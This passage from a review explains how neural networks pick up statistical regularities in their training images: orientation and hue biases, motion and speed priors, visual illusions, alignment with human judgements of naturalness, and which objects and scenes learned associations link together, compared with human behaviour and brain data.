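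All three networks were most sensitive to orientations near horizontal and vertical, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers. It was absent in networks with random weights and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights of trained ones. They then retrained convolutional networks on ImageNet with every photograph rotated by 45 degrees. These networks became more sensitive to diagonals and less to horizontals and verticals, so the training images must cause much of the effect.

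However, some extra sensitivity to horizontals and verticals remained after the rotation. Benjamin and colleagues traced one source of it to overlapping pooling steps, which sample the image on a rectangular grid. To avoid this problem, they tested hue, which a grid of pixels should not affect. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that are common in ImageNet, and when they shifted every hue in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour wheel, its sensitivity shifted too.

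### Why training favours common features

Efficient coding, the usual explanation for the oblique effect in animals, fits these networks poorly. It holds that a brain has a limited number of noisy neurons and so should devote more of them to what it sees often. Trained networks have no internal noise, and their hidden layers can have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues propose instead that gradient descent, the step-by-step weight adjustment used in training, learns common features first, so a network remains more sensitive to them if training stops before it has learned the rest equally well.

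The simplest case is a network with one weight matrix that has to reproduce its input, $\hat{x} = Wx$. The perfect solution is to copy everything, which treats all features equally. Now split the images into principal components, patterns that vary independently of one another across the training set. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of component $i$ and $w_i$ the fraction of it that the network reproduces. If the weights start at zero and the steps are small, gradient descent on the squared error gives

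$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \lambda_i(1 - w_i), \qquad w_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where $t$ is training time in suitable units. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and another has a variance of 1. At $t = 0.5$, the network reproduces 86 per cent of the first and only 39 per cent of the second. Both fractions approach 100 per cent if training continues for long enough. No shortage of units or noise is involved.

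Real networks are nonlinear, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics can't predict exactly which features such a network will learn first. They therefore trained a nonlinear three-layer network to sort striped patches by angle, and made some angles more common than others. A common angle gives the network more chances to learn its label, which could by itself make the network more sensitive to that angle. To rule this out, the researchers randomly deleted labels, more often for common angles, until the training set contained the same total information about each angle. The network was still more sensitive to the common angles. But frequency alone was not enough, since the network did not learn features that gave no information about the labels.

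Learning order is probably only part of the explanation. *Representation Biases* describes experiments in which networks represented easy features more strongly than hard ones. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

### Orientation in newer models

Later studies examine larger vision transformers but address slightly different questions. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested models including DINOv2, DINOv3 and OpenCLIP with striped patches at 36 angles. They used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely the differences between a layer's responses followed the differences in angle. In most models, the match was closest in the early or middle layers. During OpenCLIP's training, early and middle layers gained units that responded selectively to orientation, while deep layers lost them.

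This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the oblique effect is stronger in deeper layers, because the two studies measured different things. Mohan and colleagues measured how well a layer separates orientations, not which ones it separates best, while Benjamin and colleagues compared angles within a layer. A deep layer could therefore carry less information about orientation overall and still favour horizontals and verticals more strongly.

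Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, tested for a preference by fine-tuning a vision transformer to report the angle of a line. The model's errors were smallest at 180 degrees (horizontal), regardless of the line's length, width or colour. Bahador interprets this as an oblique effect, but allows that the architecture may contribute. Another possible cause is how the angles were coded. The model's answers ran from −1 to 1, with 180 degrees at 0, so a model whose uncertain answers drift towards the middle of the range would also do best there.

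Evidence from commercial models is suggestive but not conclusive. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports that models were accurate when an eye-chart letter E faced right, and that their errors were concentrated on a single direction. The paper attributes this to training images, in which most things appear in their usual pose, and mentions the oblique effect, a preference for horizontal and vertical lines, as a related cause. The usual pose is the better explanation. An E has horizontal and vertical strokes whether it faces up, down, left or right, so a preference for them would not favour one direction over the others.

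None of these studies retrained a model on rotated photographs. The causal evidence still comes from the older convolutional networks.

### Motion

Animals' visual systems also favour some directions of motion. In mouse visual cortex, more neurons respond best to horizontal or vertical motion than to diagonal motion. Experience might explain this, since animals see many things fall or move along the ground. Rideaux and Welchman (2020) tested that idea in *But Still It Moves* using MotionNet, a small convolutional network that has one hidden layer and estimates how an image is moving.

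MotionNet was trained on six-frame clips made by sliding small patches of photographs in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds. Each of the 64 combinations appeared 1,000 times. After training, the network identified the right combination for about 80 per cent of new clips, where guessing would give 1.6 per cent. More of its hidden units responded best to horizontal and vertical motion than to diagonal motion, even though every direction had been equally common in training.

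To find the cause, Rideaux and Welchman trained new networks on different clips, again with all directions equally common:

| Training clips | Direction that most hidden units favoured |
|---|---|
| Photographs | Horizontal and vertical |
| Photographs rotated by 45 degrees | Diagonal |
| Round dots | None |
| Dots stretched horizontally or vertically | Horizontal and vertical |
| Dots stretched diagonally | Diagonal |

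Ten networks were trained on each kind of clip, so chance differences in starting weights are unlikely to explain the preference for certain motions. The preference came from the shapes in the still images. This makes sense because a small part of a moving edge reveals only the motion at right angles to the edge, so a unit that responds to vertical edges, which are common in photographs, is well suited to detecting horizontal motion.

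MotionNet also reproduced an illusion in which people tend to judge a moving pattern as slower when its contrast is low. A popular explanation is that most things in the world move slowly or not at all, so the brain relies on a "slow world" prior when the evidence is poor. But MotionNet could not have learned such a prior, because it was trained on all speeds equally often.

MotionNet judged low-contrast patterns as slower because of the biases of its units. Lowering the contrast shrinks the contribution of the weights but leaves the biases unchanged, so the biases have more influence on the answer. They favoured slow speeds because of another regularity in photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so an image that moves slowly changes little from frame to frame, and the clip as a whole has lower contrast. Low contrast is therefore weak evidence of slow motion. When Rideaux and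 Welchman reversed this relationship in the training clips, the new networks judged low-contrast patterns as faster. Networks trained mostly on fast clips, but with the natural relationship intact, still judged them as slower.

In the earlier one-unit example of a prior stored in a bias, the bias equalled the log odds of the two answers. But MotionNet's biases favoured slow speeds even though these were no more common than fast ones, so an experimenter cannot infer how common an answer was from the bias that favours it.

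Rideaux and Welchman also tested eight people. If uncertainty makes people fall back on a slow-world prior, any kind of uncertainty should make motion look slower. The researchers created uncertainty without lowering the contrast, by making a pattern's speed fluctuate around its average. People's judgements varied more than they did for low-contrast patterns, but the fluctuating patterns did not look significantly slower. Low-contrast patterns did look slower, and the difference between the two conditions was significant. The sample was small, but the result favours a learned link between contrast and speed over a general expectation of slow motion. MotionNet is a very small network from 2020, trained on sliding photographs. Testing a current video model trained on real footage would better show how far its results extend.

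### How a learned prior changes a layer

Many statistics vary together in photographs, which makes it hard to see how a hidden layer encodes any one of them. The small feedforward network that Quax and colleagues trained in 2021 is easier to analyse because its input represents a single number. When it had to choose between two classes, its units for the more likely class developed higher biases.

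In another task, the network had to estimate the number itself, again without being told how common each value was. The numbers came from a bell curve centred on zero, and the researchers trained separate networks on wide and narrow curves. Suppose the noisy input points to a value $m$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$, and the bell curve has mean $\mu_s$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$. The best estimate is then

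$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_s^2\, m + \sigma_r^2\, \mu_s}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

If the input indicates a value of 6 with a variance of 5, and the bell curve is centred on zero with the same variance, the best estimate is 3. If the bell curve's variance is 100, the best estimate rises to 5.7. The networks' estimates closely matched the best estimates, including the pull towards zero.

The hidden layer changed differently than it had in the classification task. A tuning curve shows how strongly a unit responds to each value, usually as a hump. In the network trained on the narrowest range, the humps were narrower and had shifted so that their steepest parts lay over the most common values. A small change in the input alters a unit's activation most where its curve is steep, so this network was most sensitive to those values. Benjamin and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity in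 much larger networks.

Making a class more common increased the number of active units in one task, while narrowing the range of numbers reduced it in the other. Quax and colleagues suggest that this difference could help explain why brain studies disagree about whether expected stimuli produce more or less activity. In neural networks, stronger activity alone does not show that a stimulus was common in training. The experiment used simple artificial inputs, and Quax and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms appear with natural images.

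### Brightness and colour illusions

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (2025) attributes such effects to the way human vision judges brightness relative to the surroundings, which keeps objects looking stable when the lighting changes. If illusions are a side effect of adapting to natural images, networks trained on such images might show them too.

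In *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained six small networks to remove noise, blur or both from photographs. They then ran five classic brightness illusions through these networks and an existing 17-layer denoising network. In four of the illusions, identical grey shapes look different because of what surrounds them. In the fifth, the Chevreul illusion, evenly grey bands seem lighter on one side and darker on the other. Each network outputs an image, so the researchers could check whether it had lightened or darkened the grey areas, and whether people see the same change.

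| Network's task | Hidden layers | Illusions that matched human perception | Illusions that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | 2 | 4 of 5 | Chevreul |
| Remove blur | 2 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Remove both | 2 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Remove noise | 4 | 3 of 5 | Gradient, Chevreul |
| Remove blur | 4 | 4 of 5 | Dungeon |
| Remove both | 4 | 5 of 5 | None |
| Remove noise (existing network) | 17 layers in total | 2 of 5, both very weak | Hong-Shevell, White, Chevreul |

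The small networks did well here, but the test was lenient. A grey shape can only become lighter or darker, so a network that changed it at random would match people half the time. The six networks also had similar designs and learned from the same photographs, so their results are not independent.

Colour was a stricter test. The small networks reproduced most colour versions of the illusions, but the two-layer ones got the gradient version backwards. The researchers then simulated an experiment in which people see a coloured patch on a coloured background and adjust a second patch, on a neutral background, until the two look the same. People see the first patch's colour as shifted away from that of its background. In the small networks, it shifted towards the background colour instead, and with four hidden layers the shift was about as large as in people.

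Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a linear filter could account for about 95 per cent of the small networks' output. For colour, this filter acted as a blur, which mixes the background into the patch and so can only pull the patch's colour towards the background.

A shared error is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In some illusions, a shape looks to people more like its surroundings than it is, and blurring the image would give the same result however human vision works. Telling the two apart requires an illusion where blurring and human vision give different results, and there the small networks did not match human vision. The 17-layer network was much better at removing noise and had almost no illusions. Whether learning from photographs produces illusions therefore depends on the task and on how the network solves it.

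Diffusion models, a newer kind of network that generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps, have produced similar effects. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran this process in reverse, starting from an illusion with two identical grey squares. Over the first 20 steps, the square that people see as lighter became lighter than the other. The researchers propose that the model distorts illusions towards what it learned in training because illusions are unlike natural images. They also used diffusion models to create new illusions and confirmed that these worked on people. Predicting a new illusion is better evidence than reproducing a famous one, though it doesn't show that the brain works in the same way. The effect builds up over repeated passes through the network, so a single feedforward pass may not be enough to produce it.

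### Human judgements of naturalness

Image generators learn much more than the statistics of edges and colours. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) tested whether what they learn matches people's sense of what looks natural. The study covered 25 image and video generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to models released in 2026. Each model received images with added noise and predicted, in a single pass, what would restore them. The prediction error, or loss, roughly measures how improbable an image is under the model.

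The raw loss was almost useless for this purpose because it depends heavily on how complex an image is. Removing a shadow can lower it, for example, even though the scene then looks wrong. Fukiage therefore compared two versions of the same image:

$$u = L_{\text{modified}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

A positive $u$ means that the change made the image less probable under the model. In 140 photographs of faces, the eyes and mouth were flipped upside down in the modified version. People find this grotesque in an upright face but hardly notice it when the whole face is upside down, which is known as the Thatcher effect. In 288 pairs of computer-generated scenes, the modified version had a shadow, a reflection or the direction of the light altered so that it no longer fitted the rest of the scene. About 250 people rated how natural the images looked.

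The generators showed the Thatcher effect. On a scale that adjusts for the spread of each set of scores, the typical model's loss rose by 2.24 for upright faces and 0.84 for inverted ones, while human ratings fell by 2.73 and 1.09. Across individual pairs, the median correlation between models and people was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. Some of the agreement on faces reflects the difference between upright and inverted faces. After the average for each condition was subtracted, the median correlation for faces fell to 0.41, but each model's correlation remained positive.

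These correlations could arise if both people and models responded only to how much an image had changed. Fukiage checked this with standard measures of image difference, which correlated only weakly with the ratings. Networks trained to represent images, such as CLIP and DINOv3, correlated more strongly. The five best had a median correlation of 0.66 for faces, compared with 0.82 for the five best generators, even though Fukiage chose those networks' layers for their agreement with people.

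Some generators learn from images that people selected for their appeal, or receive further training on human preferences, which could directly produce agreement with people. But models trained only on ImageNet also agreed with them about faces, with a correlation of up to 0.58. Unlike the experiments with rotated photographs, this study did not retrain models on altered images, so it cannot show which regularities in the training data produced the agreement.

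The models differed most clearly from people on reflections. People strongly objected to reflections whose colour was slightly wrong, while the models' loss barely changed. Larger models were more sensitive to faulty reflections in general, but their rankings of which ones were worst were no closer to people's.

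## Do networks learn which objects and scenes belong together?

In photographs, some edges and hues are more common than others, and certain objects tend to appear together, such as ovens and fridges or forks and plates. To test whether hidden layers learn these pairings, several research groups have shown networks objects without their surroundings.

### Pairs of objects on white backgrounds

Aminoff, Baror and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior*, used 73 pairs of objects that people associate, such as a bicycle and a helmet, or an easel and a palette. They collected five photographs of each object, 730 in all, each on a white background, and ran them through VGG16, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. That task doesn't explicitly require the network to learn that easels go with palettes.

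For each pair, they calculated a ratio at 13 of the network's layers:

$$R = \frac{\text{average similarity between the two related objects}}{\text{average similarity between either of them and unrelated objects}}$$

Similarity is again the correlation between a layer's activations. If easels correlate with palettes at 0.2, and both correlate with unrelated objects at 0.1, then the ratio $R$ is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the layer does not distinguish related objects from unrelated ones. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated the same ratio for different pictures of one kind of object, such as two easels.

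Two of the 73 pairs had ratios several orders of magnitude above the rest, so Aminoff and colleagues left them out and analysed 71. A ratio can grow this large when its denominator is close to zero, which makes it a fragile measure. Among the remaining pairs, the average ratio rose with depth and reached 2.01 in the last hidden layer, compared with 3.05 for objects of the same kind. In that layer, objects that belong together, such as an easel and a palette, were on average about twice as similar as unrelated objects, and objects of the same kind, such as two easels, were about three times as similar.

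The effect was already statistically significant in the fourth layer, where the ratio was barely above 1. Units in that layer respond to only a few pixels and cannot recognise an easel, so this part of the effect must come from how the objects look. Yet Aminoff and colleagues compared the pictures' pixels and edge directions and found that related pairs looked no more alike than unrelated ones. Those two checks must therefore have missed some resemblance, and they could have missed more that later layers detect. An untrained VGG16 would have been a useful baseline.

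Aminoff and colleagues found the same association in ten other networks, including AlexNet, two ResNets and a network with recurrent connections, so the result does not depend on one design. Networks trained to recognise objects had higher ratios than networks trained to recognise scenes, which is surprising because scene recognition would seem to depend more on which objects go together.

### Agreement with people

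Aminoff and colleagues also showed people the related pairs, mixed with unrelated ones such as a hairdryer and a bird. They then correlated people's answers with the ratios from VGG16's last hidden layers.

| Task | Participants | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, related pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how related the objects are, from 1 to 6 | 32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Decide whether they belong to the same context | 20 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
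| Decide whether they would be in the same photograph | 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The correlations in the third column are high mostly because the related and unrelated pairs form two well-separated groups. In the first task, people gave related pairs an average rating of 5.02 and unrelated pairs 1.88. A network that could only sort pairs into "related" and "unrelated" would still correlate very strongly with these ratings. The last column tests whether networks also capture which related pairs are more strongly associated than others. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation among related pairs, compared with 64 per cent for a correlation of 0.8.

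The figure is lower partly because people rated nearly all the related pairs highly, which leaves less variation to explain. Random noise in the ratings is a less likely cause, since the ratings from one half of the participants correlated at 0.69 with those from the other half. With only 71 pairs, the estimates are also imprecise, so a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.42. Only the result for the second task was significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing many layers.

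Reaction times gave slightly better evidence. In the first two tasks, people responded faster to the related pairs that VGG16 represented as more similar, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.27. These correlations were significant only from layer 20 onwards, which fits with similarity in early layers reflecting appearance. VGG16 therefore separates associated objects from unrelated ones fairly well, but it predicts poorly how strongly people associate them.

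### Associated objects or similar kinds of object

Some of the related pairs are also objects of the same kind. An oven and a fridge, for example, are both kitchen appliances. A network that grouped objects by kind would give this pair a high ratio even if it had learned nothing about which objects share a room. Aminoff and colleagues allowed for shared categories only in the denominator, where, for example, they did not count a bicycle helmet as unrelated to a football helmet. They kept pairs like the oven and fridge in the numerator, so the average of 2.01 probably reflects both objects being of the same kind and objects being found together.

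A stricter test would be whether a bicycle is closer to a bicycle helmet than to a football helmet. *Do Vision Models Encode Object-Level Semantic Relatedness?* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2017), since rewritten to cover much newer models, instead tested the two relations separately. It used 400 sets of three pictures from a psychology experiment, each with a main object, a related object and an unrelated object that resembles the main one in colour or shape. In 215 sets, the related object is of a similar kind to the main object, as with a wolf and a dog. In the other 185, it is found or used with the main object, as with a leash and a dog. A model passes if its representation of the main object is closer to that of the related object than to that of the lookalike.

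Lee and colleagues tested 20 models on these sets and on 1,000 more made from ImageNet photographs. The models did better when the related object was similar in kind to the main object than when the two were only found together. They were also more easily misled by a similar shape than by a similar colour. Shared category and shape are therefore strong alternatives to learned context as explanations for Aminoff and colleagues' result. The ImageNet sets are the weaker test of context because their photographs include backgrounds.

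### Animals and their habitats

An animal and its habitat do not belong to the same category, so pairing the two avoids the problem. Bracci, Mraz and colleagues (2023), in *The representational hierarchy in human and artificial visual systems*, used six such pairs:

- polar bear and ice
- gorilla and jungle
- seagull and seashore
- small perching bird and tree branches
- clownfish and anemone
- ladybird and leaves

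There were 48 pictures, four of each animal and four of each scene. The animals had neutral backgrounds, and the researchers paired them by body shape. The polar bear and the gorilla, for example, are both large mammals with a similar build, shown on similar greyish backgrounds, but they live in very different places.

The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each layer with four predictions about which pictures it would represent similarly: pictures with a similar overall layout, as measured by a standard image description called GIST; the four pictures of the same animal or scene; all animals with each other and all scenes with each other; and each animal with its own habitat. Partial correlations isolated the contribution of each prediction.

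Bracci and colleagues tested AlexNet, a VGG network, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. In all four networks, the early layers were best explained by layout, the middle layers by the division between animals and scenes, and the last layers by the pairing of animals with their habitats. The last layers represented a polar bear as more similar to ice than to other animals' habitats.

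People who arranged the same 48 pictures by how often they see them together produced a similar pattern. Its Fisher-transformed correlation ($z$) with the networks' late layers ranged from 0.46 for AlexNet to 0.65 for GoogLeNet. Values of $z$ are close to ordinary correlations when small and somewhat larger when high. As in the first study, some of this agreement arises because both people and networks separate obvious pairs from obvious mismatches.

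The effect could still arise because polar bears and ice are both white, since a late layer might respond to pale textures that GIST does not describe. A crude resemblance is unlikely to explain an effect that appears late in the network, but a subtle one could. Retraining the network is a stricter test of whether resemblance explains the effect.

### Changing the backgrounds in training

Bracci and colleagues built training sets in which they controlled how often objects and scenes appeared together. They cut buses, clocks, dogs, giraffes, televisions and umbrellas out of photographs and pasted them into six kinds of scene: church interiors, deserts, glaciers, underwater scenes, forests and landfill sites. The pairings were arbitrary, so any association the network learned would have to come from these images. They trained five copies of AlexNet from scratch on each set of 10,500 images.

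They then showed the networks objects without their scenes and scenes without the objects. Each object had an average of six random scenes behind it, because plain backgrounds had distorted the activations. The table shows how well the pairing of objects with their assigned scenes explained the last hidden layer.

| Training images that showed the object in its assigned scene (%) | Co-occurrence effect ($z$) |
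|---|---|
| 16.7 (chance) | 0.01 |
| 58.3 | 0.20 |
| 83.3 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.32 |

The paper calls the first condition "0 per cent", meaning that all scenes were equally likely. It gives the third as 83 per cent in the text and 87 per cent in a figure caption. The lower number is consistent with how the images were made. Four in five used the assigned scene, and the rest used a scene chosen at random from all six, which gives $80 + 20/6 = 83.3$ per cent.

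This is the clearest evidence in either study that networks learn associations from their training images. Only the pairings of objects and scenes changed between conditions, so resemblance cannot explain why the effect rose from almost nothing to 0.32. But the networks were small and had only six labels to learn, so the size of the effect is little evidence of how large it would be in networks trained on ordinary photographs. Bracci and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of principle.

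The design also suggests how the association forms. The last step of the network gives each label $k$ a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $h$ is the last hidden layer. Suppose every bus in training is on a glacier. The bus and the glacier are then equally good evidence for the label "bus", and training can use features of either to push $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{bus}}$. When the experimenter later shows the bus and the glacier separately, both activations point partly in that direction, so they are similar. If the backgrounds are random, the glacier is no evidence for any label, and training has no reason to push it towards the bus.

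On this account, the similarity arises because both pictures are evidence for the same answer, so the network need not represent a glacier when it receives only a bus. The networks' accuracy is consistent with this, since it was 85 per cent when every object had a fixed scene and below 72 per cent in the other conditions. The same training can also make networks rely on a background that is visible, which is a separate effect.

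Easels and palettes have different labels, so a shared label cannot explain why VGG16 links them. But if both objects often appear in studios, features of a studio are evidence for both labels. The directions for the two labels could then overlap, which would make VGG16's representations of the two objects more similar, even when they are shown on white backgrounds.

### Learning associations without labels

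Many newer vision models are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. A common method takes two random crops from one photograph and trains the network to give them similar outputs. The crops are meant to show parts of the same thing, but if one shows a fork and the other a plate of food, the network learns to treat forks and food as alike. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) estimates that about 15 per cent of such crop pairs from ImageNet show different kinds of object.

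Aubret and colleagues looked for the result of this training in several models, including DINO, a vision transformer. These models have a main part, called the backbone, and a few extra layers on top, called the projection head, which engineers usually discard after training. The researchers cut out single objects from photographs and measured how similarly each layer represented any two of them. They then used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare this similarity with how often the two objects appear together in large collections of labelled scenes.

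The table gives DINO's results for 53 kinds of object. "Same context" is how often an object was closer to one from its own setting, such as a kitchen, than to objects from nine other settings. Guessing would give 10 per cent. "Same category" is how often a picture was closest to another picture of the same kind of object.

| Part of DINO | Correlation with co-occurrence | Same context (%) | Same category (%) |
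|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.09 | 43.5 | 92.9 |
| Projection head, first stage | 0.22 | 45.7 | 92.3 |
| Projection head, second stage | 0.33 | 50.3 | 90.3 |
| Projection head, third stage | 0.14 | 40.7 | 89.3 |

The correlation with co-occurrence more than tripled between the backbone and the second stage of the head, while the layers became slightly worse at telling objects apart, so the increase does not just reflect a generally better representation. Shared categories could still explain some of it, because a fork and a spoon count as different objects in this test but are both cutlery and also appear together. The head's advantage was much smaller on a broader set of 1,002 kinds of object, where DINO's best correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the backbone.

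Layers that better reflected co-occurrence also better matched human judgements. Aubret and colleagues compared 101 layers from many models with about four million answers in which people saw three objects and chose the odd one out. Across layers, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the set of objects. Other differences between the layers could produce this correlation, so it does not show that reflecting co-occurrence causes the better match.

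To test whether associations help a network to learn, the researchers created artificial ones by dividing the ImageNet categories into random groups, so that boats and elephants might share a group. In some of the training pairs, the second image came from a different category in the same group. With 300 groups and three pairs in ten mixed this way, accuracy at recognising ImageNet categories rose by up to 5.52 per cent. Accuracy fell when the share of mixed pairs was higher, so training still required pairs of crops from the same image.

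The researchers conclude that repeated co-occurrence speeds up the learning of categories. However, they used the labels to form the groups. With 300 groups, each contains only three or four categories, so pairing images by group gives the network a lot of information about their labels. This may account for some of the gain. Real scenes also provide information about what an object is, but that information is much noisier.

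Associations can also form between things that never share an image. In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained a network on about 3,600 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. They cropped each frame around the spot where the wearer was probably looking, and trained the network to represent crops from nearby moments in similar ways. Someone cooking might look from a knife to a pan, so the two objects appear in succession even if no crop contains both. Learning from nearby moments helped the network encode an object's typical context, especially in combination with eye movements. This training data is closer to human experience than ImageNet is, although a model predicted where the wearers were looking in all but 45 hours.

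### Comparison with the brain

Bracci and colleagues also used functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from blood flow, to scan 19 people as they looked at the animals and habitats. The sequence in the brain was roughly similar to the one in the networks. Layout was the only prediction that explained activity in early visual cortex. Further along, in the ventral visual cortex, which is important for recognising objects, activity mainly distinguished animals from scenes. In the areas most responsive to animals, this division had a $z$ above 0.84.

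Brain responses to polar bears and to ice did not become similar in any visual area the researchers examined. Responses paired animals with their habitats only in two areas of the frontal and parietal lobes that support goal-directed behaviour, and the effect there was weak (0.18 and 0.16). A network's late layers therefore group animals with their habitats, while human visual cortex seems to keep them separate. Bracci and colleagues suggest that training a network to give each image one label does little to make it separate an object from its background, whereas people need information about objects and scenes for different purposes.

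The participants' task complicates this comparison, because they had to judge how often they see each pictured item together with the previous one. The activity in the frontal and parietal areas may therefore reflect this judgement instead of a response that occurs whenever a person sees a polar bear. A whole-brain analysis also found no significant difference between where the co-occurrence effect was strong and where the other effects were strong.

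Evidence from a different task does place information about co-occurrence in visual cortex. Bonner and Epstein (2021), in *Object representations in the human brain reflect the co-occurrence statistics*, scanned four people as they looked at 81 kinds of object on meaningless textured backgrounds. The participants only had to press a button when an object looked warped, so they had no reason to think about where it belongs. The researchers used 22,210 labelled photographs to give each object eight numbers summarising which other objects it appears with. They then used these numbers to predict brain activity for kinds of object left out of the fitting.

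The predictions worked best in the front part of the parahippocampal place area, a region of visual cortex that responds strongly to scenes. There they were more accurate than predictions based on the objects' real size and how easily they move, two properties that also affect this region's responses. To limit the influence of simple appearance, the researchers chose backgrounds so that the pictures' similarity in AlexNet's convolutional layers was almost unrelated to co-occurrence.

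The two studies can both be right because they made different comparisons. Bonner and Epstein compared objects with other objects, and a kettle and a mug might produce similar activity because both suggest a kitchen. Bracci and colleagues compared objects with scenes, which the visual cortex could still keep apart. The networks do seem to mix objects and scenes more thoroughly than the visual cortex does, but that is not enough to conclude that human vision leaves learned context to later areas.

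### What language adds

Text also contains information about which things occur together. Bonner and Epstein repeated their analysis with numbers derived from about 100 billion words of text. These numbers reflected an object's category more than the numbers from photographs did, for example by grouping aeroplanes with bicycles as means of transport. They better predicted activity in brain regions that respond to objects, while the numbers from photographs did better in the scene region. If the same difference holds for neural networks, training on text should strengthen categories more than it strengthens links between objects and places.

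CLIP was an early test of teaching a vision network from text. It was trained to match images from the internet with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP's vision network that each respond to one subject in many forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". They called these units multimodal neurons, after cells in the human brain that respond to both a particular person's face and their written name.

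Many of these units also respond, more weakly, to associated things. A unit for "morning" responds to pictures of breakfast, and one for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues searched for photographs of various people giving a speech at a microphone and kept only those that showed the person's face clearly. The unit that responded most to Donald Trump also responded to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The setting was much the same for everyone, so the background is unlikely to explain why the unit responded more to some people than to others.

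The researchers judged 76 per cent of a sample of 50 units to be interpretable, but as in other studies of single units, this judgement depends on people finding a theme in selected images. For the Trump unit, they also labelled about 650 images across its whole range of activation, and more than 90 per cent of the images that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. They did not show that such units form only when a network is trained with captions, and they acknowledged that earlier vision models might contain some that nobody had found.

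A newer example suggests how captions can help. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a version of CLIP whose features are easier to interpret. One feature, which the paper labels "British", responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. A network that learned only from images would have little reason to link a banknote with a building, since they look nothing alike and seldom appear in the same photograph, but captions can link them by using the same words for both.

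CLIP also learned from far more images than most models that people compare it with, so it is hard to attribute its abilities to language. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training CLIP and DINO on the same ten million images with the same architecture. The two were about equally good at recognising ImageNet categories (65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO), but CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7 against 54.1 per cent). Where the two models differed on which images were similar, CLIP tended to group them by the type of object or by text in the image, and DINO by colour and style.

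These results show that captions strengthen categories, which fits the pattern in Bonner and Epstein's text data. They do not show that captions also strengthen links like the one between a dog and a leash. Lee and colleagues come closer to testing this, since almost half of their original sets involve such links. On those sets, models trained with language beat vision-only models of similar ImageNet accuracy by up to 22.5 percentage points. But the models were also trained on different images, which may explain part of the gap.

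Comparisons with people have the same problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language modulates vision*, compared three networks with the same architecture. MoCo learned from images alone, a ResNet learned from category labels, and CLIP learned from images paired with text. MoCo agreed least with human judgements of how similar objects are in meaning, and CLIP agreed most. CLIP also accounted for activity in the ventral visual cortex that the other two did not, mostly in the left half of the brain, where language areas usually are. However, Chen and colleagues note an earlier study in which CLIP's advantage in predicting brain activity shrank when the networks were trained on the same images.

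They therefore studied 33 people who had had strokes, to find evidence that does not depend on how the networks were trained. In patients with more damage to the connection between the visual cortex and a language region, CLIP matched visual activity less well and MoCo matched it better. Larger training sets alone would not explain this pattern, which suggests that language affects how the human brain represents objects. However, patients with more damage to this connection may differ in other ways.

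## What do hidden layers do with an object's surroundings?

A network that has learned that fish often appear in water can use visible water as evidence that a blurred shape is a fish. Experimenters measure how much a network depends on such evidence by changing the background while keeping the object the same.

### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and fish. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds, which came from another photograph of the same class in one version of the test and from a random class in another. Both versions contain the rough edges left by cutting and pasting, so any difference in accuracy should come from what the background shows.

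Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points in networks trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained on images without the object could still classify 40 to 50 per cent of images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

For 87.5 per cent of the objects, the researchers also found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. This figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it does not measure how often such errors happen in normal use. They also estimated that a network needs the background to classify about 35 per cent of the photographs, since it classified these correctly in their original form but not with a random background. This estimate is probably too high, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove useful information.

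Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran a more gradual test on 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole with image-editing software and pasted in objects of other classes. To measure how far the new object was from the old one, they used the weights $w_i$ that a classifier's last layer assigns to each class $i$:

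$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

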